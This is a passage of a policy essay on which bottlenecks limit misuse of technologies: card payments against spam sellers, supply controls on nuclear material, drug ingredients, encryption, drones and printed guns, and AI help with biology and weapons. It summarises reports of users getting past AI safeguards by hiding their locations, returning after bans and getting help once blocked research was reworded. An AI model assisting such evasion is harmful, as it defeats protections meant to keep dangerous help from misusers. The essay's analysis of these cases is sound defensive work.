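Vendors stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025, when Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, but vendors in Russia still sell verifications for other countries. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The index should show whether prices for British numbers rise once the law is in force. Such a law can protect services that display phone numbers, but it does less for a platform that trusts accounts equally wherever they come from. Labels showing where an account comes from would help a little, although the Cambridge team says people can get around them.

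Instead of creating fake accounts, attackers can steal real ones, which already have friends and a history. Experts interviewed for *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report published by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, say that verification checks and a second login step can dramatically reduce the risk of unauthorised access, though they cause honest users some inconvenience. As new fake accounts become more expensive, protecting existing accounts will matter more.

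### Why fraud depends more on payment

Fraudsters need accounts too, but they need a much smaller audience. Writing 100,000 messages costs an estimated $46, so if just one recipient pays $500, that covers the writing more than ten times over, although the fraudster must also pay to deliver the messages.

AI can take over part of the conversation with a victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both an automated chatbot and people who prompted ChatGPT by hand. If chatbots do more of this work, a few people can deceive many victims at once, but they still earn nothing until a victim pays.

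The best study of this last step, *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), traced what happened after somebody clicked on a spam email advertisement for medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, found out who registered and hosted the websites, and placed more than a hundred orders. They then assessed how easily a seller could replace each thing it depended on.

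| What the seller needed | Choice of suppliers | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | Thousands | Cheap and fast |
| A web address | About 900 registrars | Often under $1 |
| A bank to accept card payments | Very few | Days or weeks, with high fees |

Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam. The percentage is weighted by spam volume rather than sales, and the researchers assumed that websites run by the same business used the same bank. Neither point is likely to overturn the result, because the researchers found only one new bank when they placed more orders over the next four months.

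Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam did not sell anything directly. The sellers in the study also usually delivered the goods to customers who wanted to buy them, whereas scam victims pay because they are deceived.

### What happened when Visa acted

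Visa tightened its rules in mid-2011 and increased the fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeit goods. Owners of well-known brands began making undercover purchases from the sellers and reporting the accounts that received their payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) compared what happened after sellers stopped using accounts that had drawn a complaint with what happened after they stopped using accounts that had not.

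| The seller's next payment | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Did not succeed | 18% | 21% |

Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint fell out of use within a month. Most of the sellers found another bank, but moving was expensive. Banks held back part of a seller's income in case customers disputed a payment, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

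The results differed between products. After complaints about sellers of counterfeit software, purchases stopped going through in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 8 of 44 without a complaint. For online pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 with a complaint and 26 of 141 without, so complaints did not make a complete halt more likely. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it targeted every seller and pursued each new account. A bank that took on such a customer could expect trouble almost immediately. The brand owners chose their targets, so this was not a controlled experiment, but sellers' messages support the explanation. One seller wrote in late 2011 that all the software programmes had closed.

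The pharmacies suffered too. The manager of one sales network complained of a $25,000 fine for each website that sold certain brands, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Some pharmacies started to demand identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out, which drove away many genuine customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through.

Card networks do not always use this power. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down scammers. It describes customers who lost tens of thousands of dollars to a business-training company, including a semi-retired lorry driver who spent $70,000. This is probably partly because of who complains. The owners of drug and software brands had money, lawyers and evidence from test purchases, and the White House had helped arrange a quick way of handling their reports. A person who has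 lost their savings has none of these. Regulators could help by combining victims' reports into a complete case against each seller and sending it to payment companies.

*Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on private regulation by payment companies, warns that they may also cut off lawful businesses, by mistake or on purpose. A business that can no longer take card payments may not survive a long dispute, so it needs to see the evidence against it and get a quick appeal.

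### Have cryptocurrency and instant transfers weakened the control?

Card networks had control over sellers because the sellers had no good substitute for card payments. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies of spam, wrote in a comment on the Krebs on Security article that one large pharmacy network had received 96% of its revenue through cards. He added that sellers who lost card payments tried alternatives, including Bitcoin, but American customers would not use them and sales fell to about a tenth of their previous level.

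Savage named two exceptions, people who want a product very badly and people who are afraid. Victims of ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays, were willing to learn a new way to pay. Someone who believes a relative is in danger or an investment is about to double would probably do the same. Cryptocurrency has therefore weakened control over extortion and scams much more than control over counterfeit goods. The tenfold fall in sales dates from a time when few customers had used cryptocurrency, and it would probably be smaller now.

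Instant bank transfers leave much less time to stop fraud than card payments do. A card customer can dispute a payment months later, and the seller's bank is liable for it. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, often before the victim has had time to think or ask for advice. But there is still a bank at each end that knows its customer, so the banks remain a point where fraud can be stopped.

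No bank can stop or reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so control moves to the businesses where victims buy the currency and where criminals exchange it for ordinary money. These businesses can check their customers, but only if their government requires it and enforces the rule.

A bank could delay suspicious transfers, and a short delay is easier to defend if it applies to a few unusual payments rather than to everything. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million transfers are fraudulent, and that an automatic check catches 80% of frauds but wrongly stops 0.5% of honest payments. Checking every transfer would stop 80 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments. If half of the frauds are among 10,000 large payments to people the customer has never paid before, checking only those would stop 40 frauds and about 50 honest payments.

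The bank that receives the money may notice signs of fraud that the victim's bank cannot see, such as a new account that takes in payments from many strangers and empties within minutes. But it has little reason to look if the loss always falls on the victim or the victim's bank. Regulators can give it a reason by making it pay a share of the loss, much as Visa's fines gave banks a reason to examine the sellers they served.

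Stopping payments works against AI-assisted fraud whichever model the criminals use. If AI doubles the number of people they deceive, and banks stop or recover half of the money, the criminals earn no more than before. Stopping payments also works against extortion after a network intrusion. In the earlier example of a mass campaign, each breached network cost the attacker $4,200 in computing. If one victim in ten pays, the average ransom has to reach $42,000 to cover the computing, and every payment that a bank or an exchange blocks raises that minimum.

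## What stayed scarce when earlier dangerous technologies spread?

Visa's control of card payments gave it a lot of power over sellers of counterfeit software. Governments have looked for similar ways to control nuclear weapons, illegal drugs, encryption, small armed drones and printed guns, with very different results. In all five cases, something that had been hard to get became cheap or free, as capable AI models have now, and the outcome depended on what else people needed but still lacked.

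| Technology | What became cheap | What stayed scarce | Who tried to control it | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Basic design knowledge | Nuclear material | Governments and inspectors | About eighty years, with leaks |
| Illegal drugs | Production methods | Key ingredients | Regulators, through chemical companies | Usually months to a few years |
| Encryption | The software | Ease of use, at first | The US government, through export licences | Less than ten years |
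| Small armed drones | Aircraft and cameras | Trained units, and answers to jamming | Manufacturers, exporting countries and opposing armies | Often only months |
| Printed guns | Files and printers | Ammunition and reliable parts, in some countries | Lawmakers and police | Varies by country |

### Designing a bomb from published sources

In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one using only published sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth country" that analysts worried would get the bomb next. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025),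 an American research organisation.

To avoid helping the designers, the laboratory let them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer. When they had finished, a senior weapons designer told them that their device would have worked. One of those who had designed it recalled that the explosion would have been about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

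James Frank, who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known. But they chose the harder of two kinds of design, partly because it interested them more, so a country in a hurry might have finished sooner. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the practical know-how that MacKenzie and Spinardi considered hard to pass on.

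The final report also estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, well over half a billion dollars in today's money. Running them would cost another $10 million a year, including pay for several hundred people. The design had taken three person-years. Most of the expense came from making the nuclear material, and the National Security Archive still considers access to it the main barrier to getting a bomb.

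Making the material for nuclear weapons takes large plants that are hard to hide, so governments can control the material and inspectors can account for it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Scarce material only partly explains this, because rich countries such as Germany and Japan could have built weapons but chose to rely on alliances and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

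Controls on enrichment technology have also sometimes failed. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left a job in the Dutch nuclear industry with designs for enrichment equipment and information about its suppliers. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan's network sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export rules focused on complete equipment and left out many components, and some of the countries involved had weak rules or hardly enforced them.

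In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of nuclear equipment to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. After years of buying, Libya still had no plant that could make material for a weapon. In more than fifteen years export controls had not stopped the trade, but they had made it slow and expensive and given intelligence services something to look for. All the known customers were governments, which had the money and land to build such a plant.

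### Cutting off the ingredients of illegal drugs

Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so nobody can say with much confidence what the controls achieved. Drug markets, by contrast, have many producers and leave records in hospitals, courts and police laboratories.

In mid-1995 the American authorities closed a company that had been diverting an ingredient of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, to drug producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the closure as a natural experiment. They compared Californian records from before and after it, and checked whether the figures for other drugs had changed as well. The recovery times in the table come from a later review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

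| Measure | Change after the closure | Back near its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | After 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, so a change in how hospitals admitted or recorded patients is unlikely to explain the fall in methamphetamine admissions. How much of the effect came from closing the company is less clear, because a federal law on similar ingredients took effect in the same year. Other researchers credited that law with a 48% fall in methamphetamine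 admissions to Californian hospitals, and the two estimates probably describe much the same disruption.

A disruption that fades can still prevent a lot of harm. If the 50% fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily to nothing over 18 months, it prevented as many admissions as stopping them completely for four and a half months would have.

Most controls on drug ingredients have achieved less. Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 controls, and judged 14 of the controls effective.

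| Where the control applied | Controls studied | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closing a company that diverted ingredients | 2 | 2 |

Even the seven successes in retail trade make this kind of control look more effective than it was, because several reduced the number of illegal laboratories without making the drug scarcer. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) studied 35 American states that restricted sales of certain medicines between 2004 and 2006. The states acted on different dates, so the study could compare those that already had a restriction with those that did not. The restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but the study found no change in consumption or drug arrests, and no rise in price after adjusting for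 quality.

Giommoni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which estimated that the controls had raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190%. Dealers replaced the lost production by buying more from Mexico, which reduced the effect on prices by 62 to 83%. At those rates, a control that would otherwise have doubled the price would raise it by only 17 to 38%.

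Producers also switched to different supplies within the country. Congress passed four laws on methamphetamine ingredients between 1988 and 2000. Each law left some products uncovered and, according to Dobkin and colleagues, led producers to switch to them. The restrictions on medicines followed, after producers had started buying from ordinary shops.

In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, a similar control seems to have changed who supplied methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but it did find that organised crime and foreign nationals were increasingly involved. A control that stops only small producers may leave the market to more capable criminals.

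Controls on heroin and cocaine ingredients have had longer-lasting effects. After a 1988 American law came into force, the heroin supply took two to five years to recover. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that producers of these drugs cannot move as easily and have fewer chemicals to choose from. The largest reported success is a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, and there was little recovery for at least seven years.

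That is a surprisingly large effect for one rule, and the review says it needs extraordinary evidence. It suggests looking at other countries that also get their cocaine from South America, since they should have seen a similar shortage. None of the review's 26 studies looked closely at enforcement, so they cannot show whether a rule has much effect by itself or only when the police enforce it.

### Did a shortage of ingredients reduce fentanyl deaths?

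None of those studies covered fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent American overdose deaths. American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, began to fall in mid-2023, and were more than a third lower by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions. They suggest that a major disruption in supply occurred, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

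*Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026), the University of Maryland's announcement of the study, makes a stronger claim, that the shortage was most likely due to restrictions in China on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The best evidence for a common cause is that deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, which has very different drug policies.

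Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* disputes the supply explanation. It says others have credited two American presidents and the harm reduction movement, or noted that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Those losses could lower the death toll in both countries without any shortage, although they would more naturally cause a gradual decline than a sudden reversal.

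*U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that American overdose deaths from all drugs fell by a further 12% in the year to March 2026, though they rose in 430 counties. These figures do not show that fentanyl is still scarce. But if Vangelov and colleagues are right about what caused the fall, the fentanyl disruption has lasted longer than most disruptions to the methamphetamine market, even though producers can still use other chemicals and methods.

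### Encryption had no ingredient to control

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges.

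A copy of the encryption program PGP was as good as the original and cost nothing to make. US export rules were also hard to apply because software was difficult to distinguish from speech. PGP's supporters published its code as a printed book, which they could lawfully send abroad, and people in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. In a separate case, a federal court ruled that the Constitution protected source code as speech.

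Foreign companies sold encryption too. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, less than nine years after Zimmermann released PGP.

The controls did hold back companies that obeyed them. For years American firms sold a deliberately weak version of their software abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one message protected by it. Many websites still supported the weak version long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit it. The controls therefore mostly harmed ordinary users, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download it.

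Many people could not use encryption software even when it was free. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a protected email with PGP. Only a third succeeded, and three sent the secret unprotected by mistake. Few people used encrypted messages until companies built the difficult steps into their products. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on strong encryption for more than a billion users, most of whom had to learn nothing. The shortage of skill lasted for years, then ended quickly because a few engineers had automated those steps for everyone else.

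Published model weights spread just as freely, but unlike PGP, the largest models will not run on a home computer.

### Consumer drones at war

In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State used armed consumer drones against Iraqi forces in the battle for Mosul. An American general later said that the group had flown about 70 in a single day and almost stopped the Iraqi advance. The attacks became less frequent later in 2017, as the American-led coalition brought in jamming equipment, bombed workshops and took the group's territory. It is hard to tell which of these did the most to reduce the attacks.

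Manufacturers and exporting countries have tried to restrict the supply of drones. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine in 2022, and China introduced export controls on some drones in 2023. Both armies kept using Chinese drones and parts. The same motors, cameras and batteries go into toys and farm equipment, so restrictions strict enough to keep them from armies would also affect a huge number of legitimate customers.

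Ukraine built more than a million small drones in 2024. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. The rate depended on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. At those rates, an army needs to launch between two and a half and five drones for each one that arrives. It also needs people to train pilots, repair equipment, find targets and change the radio systems whenever the enemy learns to jam them. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for this work in 2024.

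Jamming protects people from drones but, unlike a control on materials, doesn't keep attackers from getting them. It becomes less effective as soon as attackers adapt, so both sides have to keep changing their methods. A defender who stops investing in countermeasures may lose the protection within months.

### Printed guns

In 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, published a file for a gun that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department ordered the group to take it down, using the same export rules that the government had once applied to encryption. By then, people had downloaded the file about 100,000 times in two days.

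Lawmakers have therefore regulated guns, ammunition and parts kits rather than the file. Britain prohibits making or owning a gun without permission, however it was made, and requires a certificate for most ammunition. In the United States, where ammunition is easy to buy, the federal government extended serial number and background check requirements in 2022 to many kits for assembling guns at home. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in March 2025. About a third of the states have their own rules on homemade guns (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*).

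In 2017 American police told federal authorities about roughly 1,600 privately made guns that they had recovered in crimes. By 2023 the yearly number was close to 27,500. It is unclear how much of this seventeenfold increase came from printing, because the government did not record how many of the guns were printed and how many were made from kits. Some of the increase may also be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns.

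In 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law aimed at 3D printers. It could require new machines to include technology that blocks gun printing. California followed in the autumn, but its law exempts existing machines. The law's main requirement cannot take effect until ASTM, a private standards body, acts, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

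The new laws resemble the American rule that new benchtop DNA synthesizers must run only authorised jobs, but printers are much harder to control. Lieb reports an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million, and that some cost only a few hundred dollars. A printer also has to recognise a gun part by its shape rather than match a sequence against a list, and Udinmwen warns that the technology could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts.

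Printed and homemade guns are often unreliable, which gives a little protection. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with largely homemade guns that kept jamming, and he still killed two people. In the United States a criminal can often get a factory-made gun instead, so the difficulty of making a good one at home limits few attacks there. That difficulty matters in countries such as Britain and Germany because they have strict rules on ordinary guns and ammunition.

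### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues more generally that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Few organisations can adopt an expensive method. Established organisations are slow to adopt a method that requires new training, career paths and habits, even when they can afford it, and newer organisations may overtake them. Civilian demand lowers the cost because armies can buy what companies already make.

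Horowitz tested the theory on cases including aircraft carriers and suicide attacks. Carriers are very expensive and require a navy to reorganise, and few navies have used them on a large scale. Suicide attacks cost little, but many older militant groups never adopted them. Younger groups adopted them more readily. Low cost alone therefore does not explain who uses a technique.

Drones fit the theory well. Civilian demand made the aircraft cheap, and militant groups and poor armies were using them within a few years. Large-scale use took longer because it required new units, training and supply. The Livermore cost estimate also fits, since making nuclear material was far more expensive than designing the weapon.

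Money does not fully explain which countries have nuclear weapons, though. North Korea is poor and has them, while many rich countries do not. Horowitz's theory is about the capacity to adopt a weapon, but countries also differ in how much they want one and in what others would do to stop them.

The theory is less useful for encryption and printed guns. It predicts that both would spread quickly, because neither costs much or requires an army to reorganise. But encryption took about 25 years to reach most people, mainly because the early programs were awkward to use, and the spread of printed guns has depended heavily on national law. The theory also assumes that a buyer with enough money can get the necessary inputs, which controls on nuclear material or drug ingredients are meant to prevent.

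The Czech drug market suggests how Horowitz's idea and supply controls might work together. The control seems to have made production harder to organise and helped groups that were already organised. If AI agents can take over planning, purchasing and communication, a small group may need less organisation, and controls that work by complicating a project would lose some of their effect. Agents would help less with jobs such as repairing drones near a front line.

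### How quickly do people find substitutes?

Nuclear material and drug ingredients are both physical goods, but control over nuclear material has lasted about eighty years, while disruptions to the methamphetamine supply have typically lasted four months to two years. Physical inputs can be controlled only as long as the alternatives remain difficult, which explains much of the difference. A country that cannot buy nuclear material has to build an enormous plant to make its own, which takes years and is likely to attract attention. A methamphetamine producer who loses one supplier can look for another, change the ingredient or leave the market to producers in a different country.

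Someone planning a single attack would probably adapt more slowly than drug producers have. Drug producers earn money from every sale, so they have a strong reason to search for alternatives, and when one producer succeeds, others copy the solution. A person planning one attack earns nothing from it, has few people to learn from and may not get a second chance.

Controls also have to work better when one failure could be catastrophic. Halving the supply of a drug for a year benefits many people, even though the rest still reaches users. Halving the number of groups that can get the material for a very destructive weapon would be valuable too, but few governments would accept the remaining risk. A temporary control against such a threat is worth more if defenders use the time to prepare, for example by making vaccines or repairing software.

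Five cases cannot show how often controls work, especially when they were chosen because their outcomes differed. Khan's network became famous because it supplied several countries and was then exposed, but published histories rarely cover buyers who were refused and gave up. They also omit networks that nobody has discovered, so it is unclear whether the record makes controls look better or worse than they are. The drug studies are skewed more narrowly, since 20 of the 26 come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine, whose producers seem unusually good at adapting.

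AI could shorten the time a control stays effective by helping people find substitutes, though drug producers have found them without AI. Giommoni and colleagues describe chemicals that producers designed solely to avoid the rules, and say these have made regulation harder over the past 15 years. None of the controls they reviewed is recent enough to show what capable AI models have changed.

How much AI shortens the life of a control would depend on how much of the delay is spent looking for a substitute. Suppose a control normally lasts 18 months because people need 12 months to find a substitute and six to set up the new supply. If AI halves the search time but doesn't speed up the setup, the control lasts 12 months. A faster search would make little difference for nuclear material, because the alternative is a plant that takes years to build.

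Regulators can also search for substitutes, even before a rule takes effect. A 2005 American rule covered chemical mixtures that could have replaced a controlled heroin ingredient. It had no measurable effect on heroin's price, purity or supply, and the review classes it as a failure. Producers were probably not using the mixtures at the time, but the rule may have removed a substitute they would have turned to later. Regulators who waited for evidence of a switch would have had to start again after each one, as Congress did four times with methamphetamine.

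## Which actors do these shortages stop?

How much a shortage matters depends on who faces it. The nuclear equipment that Khan's network sold to governments would have been of little use to a small group with nowhere to install it and nobody to run it. The table compares four kinds of actor in general terms.

| Actor | Skill | Money | Legitimate access | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
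| Lone novice | Little | Little | None | Sellers, AI companies, family |
| Trained professional | High in one field | Modest | Through an employer | Colleagues and the employer |
| Organised group | Mixed, can recruit | Moderate to large | Sometimes, through members | Police and intelligence services |
| State | High in many fields | Very large | Its own laboratories and suppliers | Foreign intelligence, inspectors |

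Controls on materials work best against novices working alone, who have to buy nearly everything from strangers and have no employer or laboratory to explain the purchases. A DNA supplier that checks a trained professional will find a real scientist at a real institution, so the professional's colleagues are more likely than sellers to notice that something is wrong.

An organised group can recruit the skills it lacks, but every extra member may expose it by talking, quarrelling or making a careless purchase. Suppose each member has a 5% chance a year of attracting police attention. The police then have a 40% chance of noticing a group of ten within a year, and a 14% chance of noticing a group of three. If AI lets a group do the same work with fewer people, it also makes the group harder to find.

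Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used its Claude models in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that the group belonged to the Houthi militia. The group already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon.

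In hacking, AI has made these actors much more alike. Anthropic found that an activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up attacks on many victims, work that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. Investigators can therefore no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who was behind it.

### Do experts gain more from AI than novices?

Most of the biology trials described earlier tested novices, and some critics think this was the wrong group. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. They may also need help with only one or two steps. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial before tightening safeguards, they may act long after the model has become useful to more capable people. An article in Time similarly complains that governments and AI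 companies pay too much attention to the lone terrorist with a virus and too little to everything else.

The critics can point out that people with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. American investigators also concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five people, though he died before any trial.

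But there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 250 million untrained adults and 250,000 people with the relevant training, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That makes 250 novices and, on average, 0.25 experts. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Situation | Novice's chance of success | Expected successes by novices | Expert's chance of success | Expected successes by experts |
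|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.0025 |
| A model that helps only experts | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0025 | 5% | 0.0125 |
| A later model that helps everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |

In the middle row, the total risk has tripled, but a trial with novices would show no uplift. In the last row, novices account for ten times as much risk as experts. Both sides could therefore be right at different times, and testing only one group would miss part of the risk.

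The result depends heavily on the assumption that motive is equally common in both groups. It may be rarer among experts, because they have careers to lose and most chose their field to do something useful. But someone who already wants to cause harm may train in the field, as members of an organised group could.

There is little direct evidence about how much experts gain, and OpenAI's 2024 planning study found no significant improvement. Experts already get most steps right in their own speciality, so they have less room to improve there. They should gain more in work outside it, such as the software in the Yemeni case, or from tools that do something no expert can do well.

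Progress in protein design mainly helps people who already have training and a laboratory. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that about one in a thousand designs for a common task worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. A small trained team that can make and test ten designs would have had about a 1% chance of finding one that worked in 2022, but would have been almost certain to find one in 2025. A novice who cannot make or test even one design gains almost nothing from this improvement.

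Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. In August 2026, it said its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which it defined as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states. Seventy per cent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The survey records opinion, which poorly predicted the results of the Active Site trial.

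Researchers could use harmless tasks to measure how much AI helps experts. Experts differ so much in experience that comparing a group with AI to a group without it would take a very large sample. It would be easier to give each expert two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Half would use AI first and half second, so that practice did not distort the comparison. Time saved would probably be a better measure than completion, since most experts would finish both tasks.

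Defenders can look for misuse by experts where they work, because experts are few and most are in institutions with safety committees, records and colleagues. The United States already requires a government background check for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Employers can also track stored material and give staff a safe way to report concerns, but none of these measures would reach a novice at home.

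### Anthropic's five cases

Until recently, there was almost no public evidence of what trained scientists with questionable projects ask AI models to do. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. All of them used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and hid their locations.

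Two cases involved research that could have made a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a funding application for work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people behind them returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same research. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest ones, whose help Anthropic describes as mainly clerical.

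In the third case, Claude wrote a complete funding application in about an hour for research on weakening a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins and had mostly medical aims. The safeguards hardly interfered with any of these three projects. Anthropic had designed the safeguards mainly to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and these users were scientists doing new work.

Anthropic's report is good evidence that scientists linked to states want to use American models for sensitive research and will hide their location to do so, but it is not evidence that any of them was building a weapon. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and says the cases do not show an imminent threat. According to The New York Times, the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. Even the scientists may not know what their work is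 for, since most of the thousands employed in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The five cases also cannot show which kind of actor is most common, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this will find state scientists and miss lone novices. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgements because it withheld the details. Its proposed remedy, verified access for trusted users, would also suit its business of selling closed models.

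That remedy is still reasonable for closed models, since a vaccine developer and a weapons developer can ask the same question. It has no effect on a downloaded model, and one of the Chinese weapons researchers in the same report was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

### Why states need a different answer

A state can train its own specialists, build its own laboratories and make materials it cannot buy. It can also issue the permits that a foreign supplier would ask to see. Export controls may delay a state programme for years, as they did in Libya, but they seldom stop a determined government.

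States have had other reasons not to use biological weapons. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, judged large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A February 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, cites Michelle Bentley's research on the taboo that has kept states from using the biological weapons they had. AI could weaken the first reason by making the weapons more precise, but it does not remove the taboo.

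Governments usually try to deter other states by convincing them that an attack would fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening to retaliate (deterrence by punishment). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that neither is sufficient any longer against biological threats, because capabilities that once needed a state programme are spreading to many more actors. It proposes making a country so good at detecting, tracing and containing outbreaks that an attacker would expect to gain little.

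Punishing attackers also requires identifying them. Participants in an April 2026 workshop widely expected any attacker to act covertly, according to a summary by CGSR, the security research centre at the Livermore laboratory. Defenders would then have to find out quickly whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. The summary says that most of the technology needed for this exists but that nobody has combined it into a working system.

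Tracing an attack and limiting its damage reinforce each other. Suppose a government expects to gain 100 units from a secret attack and to lose 300 if others identify it. The attack is not worthwhile if the chance of identification is above one in three. If vaccines and protective equipment halve the expected gain, that threshold falls to one in six. The calculation assumes a government that weighs gains against losses, so it does not apply to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care who finds out.

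Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to improve tracing by turning a government research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. They would add a reference library of the characteristic traces left by laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens. The library would be least useful against a laboratory nobody knew about. They also want talks with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism.

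### Nine measures against six kinds of attacker

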